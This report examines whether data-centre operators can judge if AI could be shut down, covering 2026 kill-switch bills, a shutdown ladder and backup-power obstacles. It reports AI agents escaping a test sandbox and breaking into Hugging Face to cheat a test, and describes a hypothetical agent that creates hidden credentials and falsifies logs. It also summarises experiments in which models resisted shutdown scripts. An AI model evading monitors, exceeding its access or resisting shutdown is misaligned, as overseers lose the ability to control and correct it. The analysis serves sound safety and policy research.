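# How hands-on infrastructure experience shapes judgments about whether AI can be shut down

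## Why does it matter what operators think about switching AI off?

Shutting down an artificial intelligence (AI) system means stopping every running copy of it and keeping it stopped. Much of the physical work would fall to operators, the people who run data centres, power and cooling plant, servers or networks. A data centre is a building that houses servers and the power, cooling and network links they need. Operators' hands-on experience is the practical familiarity they gain from running, repairing and restarting this equipment, as distinct from knowledge of how AI models behave. Many people assume that this experience makes operators the best judges of whether anyone could switch off a dangerous AI system. This may be true, but the experience could also make them overconfident.

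### The events of 2026

Shutting AI down became a practical question in the summer of 2026. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department issued an export control directive that took the two most powerful models of the AI company Anthropic offline. Democratic congressman Ted Lieu wrote that the government had judged the models' guardrails too weak to prevent catastrophic cybersecurity incidents. The block was temporary, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

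In July, some AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps without a person directing each one) escaped from an isolated environment where OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing the hacking skills of several models. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, reported the company's disclosure on 21 July and said the agents were looking for a way to cheat on the test. In August, OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company attributed most of the activity to a research model that it had never meant to release, running under reduced safeguards, and called the incident a "warning shot".

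Two days after the July disclosure, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. They said that developers of the most powerful systems should keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The bill would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such a company to act after a "covered incident". Covered incidents would include sabotage of a shutdown instruction and unintended conduct by a system that kills ten people or does $100 million of damage. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day. A company could petition against the order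 within 48 hours, but would have to obey it in the meantime.

DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) explained that the "switch" is the company concerned disabling or throttling its own technical processes, not a physical device, so the scheme depends on that company's cooperation. The bill was still in committee in mid-September, as Hall reported in *What even is an AI kill switch?*. Other politicians proposed two more bills later that month, which McEachran (2026) described in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. These were the AI Emergency Button Act and the Stop Rogue AI Act, under which a federal standards institute would write guidelines for controlling AI agents.

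On 18 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on AI oversight. It put the state's Government Operations Agency in charge of speeding up recent AI laws, according to *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances 'Kill Switch'* (2026). It also covered independent safety audits and a proposed emergency kill switch, Cirrone reported in *Newsom advances AI 'kill switch' mandate under new California executive order* (2026). Newsom had vetoed a kill switch two years earlier (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). Five days after the order, he named experts to help carry it out (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

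The British government, by contrast, rejected a proposal by Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, to let ministers order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems inside them, in an emergency (UK Parliament, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*). The Cabinet Office said on 11 September that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*). The government had already declined to back Sobel's separate bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI, but had left open narrower national security measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham urged nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). A government can want controllability, meaning that people can stop,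 restrict or correct an AI system when they decide to, and still doubt that a state-held switch would provide it.

Several of these plans depend on the judgment of someone close to the machines. Under the American bill, a company would have to confirm to the Secretary that it had carried out an order, and inspectors could check. Under Sobel's amendment, companies that run data centres would have to install shutdown equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. (Both texts use "operator" mainly for a company, but here it always means an individual worker.) OpenAI has already changed its procedure. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, an AI monitor now alerts staff to activity that looks dangerous, and they must pause it unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. That gives staff little time to find out if they are wrong about what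 stopping the activity achieves.

Operators can do harm by overestimating or underestimating how easy it is to switch AI off. Legislators who hear from confident operators that anyone can do it may see no need for other safeguards. If operators wrongly think the task is hopeless, people may not build cheap, useful cutoffs.

### Two opposed intuitions

One intuition is that AI can be shut down because it is software running on chips, which stop when the electricity does. People supply that electricity, maintain the backup batteries and generators, and know which breaker feeds which row of machines. Keeping a server room running is hard even when everyone wants the machines on, so on this view an AI that nobody can stop is easiest to imagine for someone who has never had to do that job. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, told Hall that a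 local cutoff is "probably technically trivial". "You literally unplug a cable," he said. President Trump has expressed similar confidence, saying of AI systems that we "always have something to stop them", as Axios reported.

The opposing intuition is that hands-on experience could make operators too confident that AI can be shut down. An operator may have cut the power to servers hundreds of times, but none of them was running a system that might anticipate the shutdown and act first, which is the worry about advanced AI. An AI model also consists of weights, a file of learned numbers that people or programs can copy to other machines. Cutting power to one building stops the copies that depend on that power, but not copies running elsewhere. Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, contrasted AI with a factory, where one big switch stops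 every machine. He told Hall that for AI, such a switch is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality".

Some of this disagreement is about scope. Vermeer said that the local case was a matter of unplugging a cable, but that doing it on a global scale would be almost impossible. An operator who says "I can cut the power to this hall" and a researcher who says "nobody could recall an AI that had spread" can both be right. People still dispute whether those who are right about the hall carry their confidence over to the wider claim. This is an empirical question about human judgment, though nobody can yet run the full test.

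The July incident gives each side some evidence. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out one of OpenAI's internal software services. Staff opened a security incident the next day, fixed the weaknesses they knew of and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. Another team at the company had seen agents misbehaving in late May, but OpenAI wrote that the significance of this was not apparent to the leaders handling the July response. Within days the agents had regained internet access, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI repaired its systems competently but misread what was running on them, which is roughly what sceptics of hands-on experience would predict.

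Yet OpenAI eventually found the agents through conventional security work too. On 19 July, an alert about unusual use of credentials led staff to the agents, and staff began stopping the test runs that day. Hugging Face had announced an intrusion three days earlier, without knowing that OpenAI's models were behind it. This case is weak evidence in either direction because it is a single incident, the account is the company's own, and the people involved were security staff and their managers, who only marginally fit the definition of operator. The failure in early July may also have had more to do with how teams shared information than with how well anyone knew servers.

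### Three kinds of knowledge

Judging whether we could switch AI off takes at least three kinds of knowledge, and few people have all of them.

Operators learn about a facility's equipment at work, including what keeps running when the mains supply fails, which machines share a circuit, whether a remote command still works once the network is down, and how long a restart takes. Outsiders often know these things only from diagrams.

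Knowledge of AI behaviour covers what a model is likely to do, including whether it would hide its activity, enlist other agents or persist after a setback. OpenAI's engineers lacked this knowledge when they responded in early July. They knew enough about the service they were rebuilding, but they also needed to know that the outage was a symptom of agents working together against their restrictions, and that the agents would probably look for another way out.

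Knowledge of institutions and law covers who may order a stop, on what grounds, and whether they would. The June episode was almost entirely about these questions. A trade directive took two leading models offline, and no account of it mentions anyone throwing a breaker. Lieu complained that officials had to improvise with a blunt instrument, with no option between inaction and a shutdown "felt around the world". The newer proposals also leave much unsettled. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argued that it remains dangerously unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. Vermeer argued that a company's managers may hesitate even where the engineering is easy, because a shutdown loses the company money and weakens its competitive position.

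Years spent running a data centre would not help much in deciding whether the July incident legally counted as "loss of control". Here the term means a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system, and by that standard the incident was at least a brief and partial case. Under the AI Kill Switch Act's definition, a system must be pursuing an unintended goal "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents began inside a structured test and then left it, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether the Secretary could have issued an order on that ground.

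Hands-on experience seems to build the first of these bodies of knowledge, some of the institutional kind (an operator usually knows who in the building can authorise a power cut), and little knowledge of AI behaviour. However, someone who runs the computing clusters on which a laboratory trains its models may see a good deal of odd model behaviour, though the job title alone isn't evidence that they have.

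### Why accuracy is hard to score

Accuracy is how closely a person's judgments match what turns out to be true. Calibration is how closely their stated confidence matches how often they are right. When a well-calibrated person gives events a 90% chance, about 90% of them happen. Suppose a network engineer and an electrician each answer ten questions about what a power cut would do to their building. The engineer claims to be 95% sure of each answer and gets eight right. The electrician claims to be 70% sure of each and gets seven right. The engineer is more accurate, but the electrician is better calibrated, so the electrician's stated confidence would be more useful to a manager deciding when to seek a second opinion. Experience could improve one of these properties without improving the other, or while making it worse.

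Scoring either one requires outcomes, and nobody has yet had to shut down a dangerous AI system that was resisting across many sites. According to Axios, researchers do not know whether humans could stop a system designed to evade them. The two stops of summer 2026 fall well short of testing this. Anthropic's models went offline after a government directive, and OpenAI halted test runs that it had started itself. These cases confirm what few people doubted, that a company can stop its own models when it chooses to or has to.

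Even a real emergency would only partly test an operator's judgment. If an operator gives a shutdown a 90% chance of working and it fails, the operator may have been badly wrong, or this may have been one of the expected one-in-ten failures. Assessing an operator's calibration requires many such estimates. Also, many statements about switching AI off are too vague to score, because the speaker doesn't name a system, a set of sites or a deadline.

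The first of two ways around the missing outcome is to break the shutdown into parts and test judgments about each, since some parts already have results. One part is noticing that something is wrong. Axios reported that when Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times against each of 40 simulated attacks, half of the attacks escaped detection every time and only eight were reliably caught. Anyone who had predicted "we would spot it" could compare that prediction with those figures. Judgments about power are easier to test, because an operator can predict what will happen when the supply fails, then cut it and see. These tests give direct evidence, but only about the part tested. A person could judge every part well and still misjudge the whole, since a resisting system would presumably target the weakest part.

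The other way is to look at similar people in fields where the outcomes are known, such as workers who live with an industrial hazard, or engineers whose predictions about their own systems were later checked by others. This evidence can show whether, and under what conditions, practical familiarity tends to improve judgment or cause overconfidence. But it applies to AI only by analogy, because the hazards in those fields were mostly machines and materials that could not anticipate what the people in charge would do.

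## What has to go right for a shutdown to work?

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, examines how American authorities could stop an AI system that had escaped the control of the company running it. It provides a useful list of the parts of a shutdown, against which people's judgments can be tested. The paper concludes that officials could not lawfully cut the system's electricity fast enough, and that if private companies refused to act, the realistic route to a shutdown would be through the courts. An operator who says "we could just switch it off" is predicting that at least one of the measures in the paper would work.

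### Six rungs, from detection to the grid

Colgan and colleagues put the possible responses in order, with cutting the grid supply last because it is the least precise and most costly.

1. Detection and monitoring. The developer that built the model, or the company that deploys it, has to notice the problem. This fails if the system conceals what it is doing or if nobody is watching closely enough.
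2. Voluntary network disconnection. The developer or a cloud provider (a company that rents out computing) cuts the system's connections and cancels its credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and accounts it uses. This fails if the system holds credentials that no human knows about.
3. Model-level shutdown. The developer stops the model's software, which doesn't help if copies are already running on machines that the developer does not control.
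4. Facility-level shutdown. The company that runs the data centre turns the machines off. That company may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised. A court order could overcome a refusal, but would take time.
5. Compelled network disconnection. Officials make outside companies cut the site off from the internet. These include transit providers, which carry traffic between networks, and colocation companies, which rent out space for other firms' servers. A single missed route is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable, untested or both.
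6. Grid disconnection. A utility, the body that balances the grid or a government cuts the electricity. Backup power may keep the site running, or the system may use computers in another country.

Operators would do most of the work at the facility rung and some of it at the two network rungs. They would usually play little part in detection, though they might be the first to notice an odd server load or traffic pattern.

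People would turn to the grid only after everything else had failed. Colgan and colleagues describe four ways this could happen: the developer won't act, the developer can't act, the system has turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or nobody can agree in time that the system is out of control. They stress that these failures are not independent, because a capable system could cause all four by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people who would otherwise order a shutdown.

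Counting safeguards can make a shutdown seem more likely to work than it is, because the safeguards may fail together. Suppose an engineer gives each of four safeguards a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that all four fail is one in 10,000. If one successful deception defeats all four, the chance could be close to one in ten. Engineers know this problem well from ordinary equipment, where a single flood can ruin both the main pump and the spare, but an AI resisting shutdown might also disable the backups deliberately.

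There is some direct evidence about the early steps of a shutdown. Colgan and colleagues note signs that agents in tests can evade monitoring, and that agents have acquired and used credentials unknown to the people running them. For the later steps, the best evidence comes from ordinary power failures, in which no AI system was trying to stay on.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts the options differently, into "intervention levels" that run from chips and buildings to the software and communications through which an AI system acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have technical control of a switch and can carry out an order to use it. The owner need not be the company that developed the technology. Each level allows both narrow and broad actions. Someone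 can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre, and can block one internet address or the connections between many.

The CSET scheme distinguishes switching off one rack (a cabinet of servers), which is fairly precise, from cutting power to a whole building, which is crude. The ladder can give the impression that cutting power is always crude, but it is more useful than the scheme for working out what people would try after a measure had failed. CSET's piece also matches measures to incidents. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the company can filter that person's internet address or restrict access to the model. An agent that has escaped without its deployer's knowledge may call for several broad measures at once, with more coordination between their owners.

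Whoever gives the order has to know where the incident is coming from, which effective measure is least disruptive, who controls it, and how to check that it worked. An experienced operator can often say who controls a breaker and whether a machine is really off. Tracing the incident to its source is more likely to require people who know the model and its accounts.

### Why cutting the grid supply does not stop the servers

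A large data centre takes high-voltage electricity from the grid. Transformers step the voltage down, and switchgear (the breakers and switches that route and isolate current) distributes the power through the building. The power usually passes through an uninterruptible power supply, or UPS, before it reaches the racks. The UPS draws on batteries as soon as the incoming supply falters, and these only have to carry the servers until the site's generators, usually diesel, have started and taken over.

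Shalin Savalia, who works on data centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, described the changeover to backup power in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*. A static switch operates in less than one cycle of the mains current, which lasts a sixtieth of a second in America. The UPS starts supplying power from its batteries, a signal goes out to start the generators, and the facility "keeps computing without dropping a transaction". Some new AI hardware also has energy storage inside the server cabinets. According to Occam Edge's *Dark Gigawatts*, this storage responds within milliseconds and the UPS in under a second, and each has to carry the load until slower systems respond.

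All this equipment responds to a loss of voltage, whatever the cause. Cutting the supply on a government order would set off the same sequence as a lightning strike, and the servers would keep running.

Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running without the grid. Northern Virginia, which has a dense cluster of data centres, has had several such events. On the morning of 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line there out of service, and about 3,800 megawatts of data centre demand moved to backup generation without warning. It was the largest such transfer that PJM, which balances the region's grid, has experienced. In February 2025, roughly 40 data centres had also switched to backup at once after a high-voltage line malfunctioned. *A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026) reported that those sites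 had been using enough electricity for more than a million homes.

A fire in the summer of 2025 is a closer test of what happens when somebody else cuts the supply than the July 2026 event, in which the sites' own protective equipment disconnected them from a working grid. The fire knocked out a substation in Loudoun County, Virginia, and the data centres it served ran on backup power for several days, according to the state environmental agency, cited by Gottlieb in *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*. A dangerous system could therefore keep running for days after its grid supply was cut.

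Cutting the grid supply to a data centre with backup generators would eventually stop it, provided that nobody delivered more diesel. In *Never push the Big Red Button (New York City subway failure)*, a thread started by Donelan (2021) on the North American Network Operators' Group mailing list, one contributor recalled a nearby data centre where somebody had switched the building to its generators without noticing. It lost power the next day, when the fuel ran out.

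American officials can already move data centres off the grid quickly, but they do so to free electricity for other users, not to shut the servers down. During the heat of 2026, the Energy Department issued emergency orders that let grid organisations switch data centres to their own generators. The orders are tolerable because the servers stay on. Spotlight PA (2026) counted six such authorisations for PJM between May and July.

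At some planned data centres, cutting grid power would not affect the main supply. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports 12 projects that intend to rely mainly on on-site power, with a total announced capacity of about 10.6 gigawatts, though developers may not build all of it. When one small off-grid data centre in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours in July 2026, it kept running on diesel generators.

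Stopping the servers therefore means cutting the electricity between the batteries and the racks, or shutting off the grid supply, the generators and the batteries together. Operators are the people most likely to know where to do this in a particular building, and they probably also know that an instruction to "cut the power" needs to specify where.

### The big red button

Some computer rooms have an emergency power off button, which immediately cuts electricity to the equipment in the room, including battery power. *Never push the Big Red Button* (Banner, 2021) was a reply to an exchange in which Stephen Satchell, who had worked in several data centres, explained the mechanism. Pressing the button opens a contactor, a heavy electrically controlled switch, inside a breaker panel. Every circuit on that panel then goes dead, while the lights, door locks and ordinary sockets keep power. To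 restore power, staff switch off all the breakers, reset the contactor and turn the breakers back on one at a time.

What the button does varies by site. Adam Thompson, a consultant who contributed to the thread that Donelan started, knew of simpler sites where it acts on the UPS alone. At another site, it cuts the UPS output and also uses relays to disconnect the mains. Thompson believed that the button cut all equipment power everywhere he had worked, but added, "I haven't personally tested this!" That is reasonable, since a test would cut power to a working data centre. Without a test, though, an experienced operator's confidence in the button can rest on drawings and other people's accounts.

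Article 645 of the American electrical code requires an emergency power-off button only if designers use certain alternative wiring methods that it allows in computer rooms, though many people in the trade believe that every data centre must have one. When one contributor wrote that the electrical code required it locally, Donelan answered that most people, including licensed electricians, have the rule backwards. Donelan had designed data centres without the button, said that several technology companies around the world had copied the idea, and thought the design seemed more reliable.

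The history helps explain this. Donelan (2007), in *History of the EPO (Emergency Power Off)*, traced the control to an IBM recommendation that aimed to protect property rather than lives. Mainframes once cost more than the buildings around them, and insurers did not want a fire to ruin the machines. A modern company that fears interruptions most may see the button mainly as a hazard. In a building without one, staff would have to cut power to the equipment breaker by breaker or in some other way, and the time needed would depend on the site.

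Contributors to the mailing list have plenty of reasons to see the emergency power off button as a hazard. Donelan began the thread after New York's subway control centre lost power in August 2021. Investigators concluded that someone had most likely pressed the button, which had no protective cover. Other contributors described a maintenance crew that backed into an uncovered button while carrying drywall, and an employee who leaned on one while shielding a mainframe from visiting schoolchildren. The owner of one company pressed the button because a smudge between the words "POWER" and "OFF" looked like a dash, and he thought the button would turn off the emergency power.

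In those cases the button worked, but a contributor called Roy remembered one that failed in the late 1970s. Managers at a large computer facility decided to test their emergency power-off button. Staff shut down the disks and tapes, and an electrician pressed the button, but everything kept running. A wire had come loose, and the fuse in the button's circuit had blown.

People tell stories like these because they are funny or alarming, so the thread isn't evidence of how often the buttons fail. Roy's story shows that a broken button can go unnoticed until somebody presses it. Still, a working button is good evidence that AI can be switched off locally. If the button acts through a simple wired circuit, software on the servers has no obvious way to block the shutdown.

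### What happens to the grid when a large site disappears

Generators have to match demand from moment to moment. When a large amount of demand suddenly disappears, they briefly produce more power than customers are using and speed up, which raises the frequency of the current above the American standard of 60 hertz. Voltage also rises. Large enough swings can damage equipment or cause further disconnections.

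The July 2026 event followed this pattern. The first data centres to disconnect removed 2,970 megawatts of demand, and voltage rose. The high voltage then led a second group to disconnect. Demand across PJM's system fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts. Control room operators ordered generators to reduce their output and brought supply and demand back within the required limits in nine minutes, while the rules allow 30. PJM reported no significant effect on reliability.

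Savalia's article gives more detail on an earlier event investigated by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid. On 10 July 2024, a failed lightning arrester led to six faults on one line within 82 seconds. About 1,500 megawatts of data centre demand dropped off the grid, most of it at the third dip in voltage. NERC found that utility equipment had not disconnected any of it. Control schemes inside the data centres count disturbances and, typically after three in a minute, hold the site on backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. From inside each building, the transfer looked like a success. Savalia argued that no individual setting was wrong, but that nobody had coordinated the thousands of settings with one another or with the utility.

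A deliberate shutdown would remove the same demand from the grid whether someone cut the supply at a substation or pressed a button beside the racks. PJM absorbed an unannounced loss of almost 4% of its demand, so it could presumably cope with the planned shutdown of one very large site, especially if the control room had notice. Switching off dozens of sites at once would be riskier, and so would a large disconnection on a smaller grid. Utility Dive listed four sudden losses of data centre demand in Ireland, growing from 74 megawatts in January 2022 to 387 in May 2025. Grid operators have mostly been working on how to keep these sites connected. Ireland's want data centres to restore at least 90% of their demand within half a second of the voltage recovering.

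Switching everything back on also needs planning, because a large block of demand that returns without warning upsets the grid's balance in the other direction. Very little of this is visible from a server room, so an operator could be right about every breaker in the building and still not know how fast the building could safely disconnect from the local grid.

### Other copies, other owners

Even if one site is shut down safely, copies of the AI may be running elsewhere, since very capable AI systems run across multiple computers with "no single plug to pull", as Axios put it. This redundancy is partly deliberate. *Can't we just unplug it?* describes how software engineers treat any single point of failure as a devastating criticism of a design, and how they plan for services to survive someone pulling the power on some of the machines. Much of the work operators have done over the years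 to prevent accidental outages also makes services harder to shut down deliberately.

The copies may also belong to different companies. Colgan and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case in which a developer licenses a model to a mid-sized firm. The firm trains the model further to carry out commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a colocation data centre. The licence says what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the resulting agent or its hardware. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials for itself, so nobody has a full list of what it can reach. It also feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

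In this case the developer cannot stop the model, and cancelling the known credentials is not enough, but the agent is still running on particular machines in a particular building. Colgan and colleagues think a power shutdown would be most useful in this middle range of danger. The colocation company's staff could cut the power in minutes if they had permission and knew which racks were involved. But they probably wouldn't know what the agent was doing or that their customer's logs were false.

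Finding the right building is hard because a leading model takes an enormous data centre to train but far less computing power to run. The sites that could run a dangerous system are therefore smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have produced it. Someone whose experience comes from one of the giant sites might underestimate how many other places could run such a system. Colgan and colleagues also qualify their whole analysis by noting that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

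Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates two tasks that people often combine under the word "shutdown". Containment stops the incident by denying the system the computing, networks, power and other infrastructure it depends on. Neutralisation removes the threat, and people have to finish it before they relax the containment, or they will restore the conditions in which the incident started. Neutralisation may be easy when the problem is accidental, for example when several AI systems have fallen into a harmful pattern that ends once someone breaks the link between them. But a system working against its controllers may leave dormant copies on scattered devices and restart when containment is relaxed.

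Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers for accidental failures, which people can reset quickly, like the halts that stop trading when a stock market falls. Against an adversary, he recommends planned escalation that people authorise deliberately and maintain. Operators' experience comes overwhelmingly from accidents, after which the goal is to restore service as soon as possible. With an adversarial system, restoring service too early could undo the shutdown.

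There would be strong pressure to reverse a shutdown, because other services depend on the same machines. In Washington, DC, a contractor mistakenly pulled an emergency power switch at a single call centre and left the city without an emergency phone service for almost an hour, according to a news report in *Don't press the big red buttom on the wall!*, another thread on the network operators' list. Gruetzemacher warns that the most drastic containment measures, such as shutting down power systems, could cause catastrophic harm, including to people on life support. He argues that officials are more likely to authorise a shutdown if society has prepared to live through one, with resilient supplies of food, medicine and electricity.

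### When the copies have spread worldwide

Michael Vermeer, who told Hall that a local cutoff would be easy, has also studied how to counter a catastrophic system that has spread around the world. His RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), considers three extreme measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice. It deliberately excludes local measures such as cutting power to data centres.

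One option is to explode nuclear warheads in space so that their electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. The strongest pulses could induce destructive voltages in unprotected devices, but buildings weaken them. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field about tenfold. Each explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake this for an attack and respond in kind. The pulses might also damage people's ability to fight back more than they damage the AI system.

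Another option is to shut down the internet by manipulating the protocols that route traffic, disrupting the system that translates names into addresses, or physically disconnecting key equipment. This might stop copies of an AI from spreading and coordinating. But the internet has so many redundant paths in so many countries that a shutdown would probably be incomplete, and it would severely disrupt essential services. Much of network engineers' relevant experience is in keeping traffic flowing when a route fails.

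The last option is to release specialised AI programs to hunt down the rogue system or compete with it for computing resources. Vermeer regarded this as speculative and warned that people could lose control of these programs too.

Vermeer concluded that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against a system that has already spread worldwide, and that governments should focus on preventing that situation and planning together in advance. The analysis is preliminary, and much of it depends on effects that nobody can test.

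### The case that shutdown is fairly simple

Shutting down a system is fairly simple while it stays in known data centres and the people who run them cooperate. The developer stops the software, as OpenAI did with its test runs in July 2026. If that fails, staff disconnect the network or cut the power to the racks. Backup supplies complicate cutting the power, but the people on site know about them. Most of the failures on the ladder require a further problem, such as a copy that nobody knows about, a company that refuses to act or a system that has deceived the people watching it.

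Many warnings about human extinction rest on the premise that it is hard to design a competent AI agent that will stop when asked, and will not try to prevent the request, in circumstances where carrying on would lead to existential catastrophe. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) concluded that the leading arguments for this premise need substantial further assumptions and evidence.

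One argument is that an agent can do little to achieve most goals once it is switched off, so agents with very different goals will all tend to avoid shutdown. Thorstad replied that an agent may have several goals at once, including respect for what people want. Even if staying on would serve one goal, the agent might still accept shutdown after weighing them all. A catastrophe would also set back many goals. Proponents of the argument therefore need to say which goals an advanced system will have and how it will balance them.

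Another argument relies on experiments in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut them down. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction put shutdown above every other instruction.

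Thorstad objected that this was a single study of one task with nothing harmful at stake, and that most of the persistent resistance came from one model. A team at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply, and also by giving the reason for the shutdown.

Two mathematical arguments are more abstract. Elliott Thornley modelled an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone or interfere to make someone more or less likely to press it. Given six assumptions about its preferences and choices, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it keeps running to what it expects if it is shut down will always interfere to make a press less likely. Thorstad replies that the model omits the human request to stop. That request is evidence that continuing may be disastrous, and an agent that cares about people's wishes may prefer to comply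 once they have asked.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function (the measure of success it tries to maximise) consistent with good performance in training. In a situation unlike any in training, each function that favours shutting down has counterparts, with the rewards swapped around, that favour staying on. If there are enough of these counterparts, shutdown is improbable. Thorstad rejected the assumption that the functions are equally likely, because current models apply what they have learned to new situations. For example, a model that has learned not to steal one kind of snake is unlikely to steal another.

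These are good objections to confident predictions of catastrophe, but they give less support to an operator who is confident that shutdown would work. Thorstad expects critics of the experimental argument to accept that some systems resist shutdown in some situations, and people could urgently need to stop an agent that was attacking hospitals even if it didn't threaten humanity's survival. The three models that resisted most date from 2025, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether newer models would resist. Thorstad is also writing about whether an agent would comply with a request, and even a perfectly compliant system could have copies that nobody remembered to ask.

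### Which steps are an operator's ordinary work?

The table combines the ladder with the steps it leaves implicit, such as finding copies and keeping them shut down. Duties vary by site, so the last column describes a typical job.

| Step | Who would carry it out | Does an operator do this in ordinary work? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the system is out of control | The developer or the company deploying it | Rarely. Operators watch for faults in equipment and networks, which may be a symptom |
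| Agree that it has to stop | Company managers, officials or a court | Rarely, beyond knowing who can authorise a local power cut |
| Find every copy | Developers, deployers and cloud companies together | Only on the machines they run |
| Cancel credentials and cut the system's network links | The developer or cloud provider | Yes, for the accounts and links they manage |
| Stop the model's software | The developer or the company deploying it | Yes, if they run the servers concerned |
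| Cut power to the right racks | Data centre staff | Yes, for a few machines at a time, and very seldom for a whole site |
| Stop batteries and generators from taking over | Data centre staff | In part. They maintain and test backup power, usually to keep servers on |
| Press emergency power off, where it exists | Data centre staff | Hardly ever on purpose |
| Block every outside network route | Transit providers, internet exchanges and colocation companies | In part. Network engineers disconnect single links |
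| Disconnect a site from the grid and keep the grid stable | The utility and the grid's control room | No, though some coordinate planned work with the utility |
| Keep dependent services going | The organisations that provide them | In part. They move services to other machines during repairs |
| Confirm that no copy remains, and keep the system off | Everyone above | No. They normally switch equipment off in order to bring it back |

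## What do people who run infrastructure say about AI?

No published survey appears to have asked operators or network engineers whether people could shut down an AI system that was trying to keep running. The closest poll covered people in related jobs and a much easier task. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit, secure and govern computer systems, asked more than 3,400 of them how quickly they could halt an AI system because of a security incident (ISACA, 2026). Of these, 56% did not know, 32% thought they could do it within an hour, and 7% thought it would take longer.

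The 56% figure supports only limited conclusions. An auditor may not know how long a halt would take even if a colleague does. The poll also covered the AI that respondents' own organisations use, so "halting" it might mean disabling a chatbot's account, which is very different from finding and stopping every copy of a system that resists.

More worryingly, only 12% of respondents said that their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly, according to ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*. A further 39% did not know whether any documented process existed (ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026)). If the same people answered each question, the 32% of respondents who expected to finish within an hour included at least 20 percentage points from organisations without a documented, regularly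 tested process. Their estimates may still be right, but most of these people had no regular test to check them against.

### Trust in AI tools inside the data centre

Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres and researches the industry, has surveyed their owners and operators for 16 years. Its questions about AI concern software that helps run the building. One asked whether respondents would "trust artificial intelligence to make operational decisions in a data center", assuming it was "adequately trained" on historic data. The share answering yes fell from 76% in 2022 to 64% in 2023 and 58% in 2024, according to FOSS Force's *Will Generative AI Be the Robot Running the Data Center?*

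Chris Brown, Uptime's chief technology officer, attributed the fall to people learning that generative AI does most things well but is "sometimes spectacularly wrong". One or two mistakes are serious in a building where everything has to go right. He added that the industry had moved away from letting automated systems act independently, and that people grew more worried as they got closer to deciding whether to use one.

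In 2025, Uptime changed its question to ask for which uses, if any, respondents would "allow AI to make operational decisions", again assuming adequate training. Respondents can choose as many uses as they like. The first results appeared in *Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls* (Smolaks, 2025), and the next in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026).

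| Use of AI | 2025 (630 respondents) | 2026 (613 respondents) |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% |
| Predictive maintenance | 70% | 65% |
| Drafting operating procedures | 55% | 55% |
| Controlling equipment, such as cooling set points | 35% | 31% |
| Staffing and shifts | 21% | 24% |
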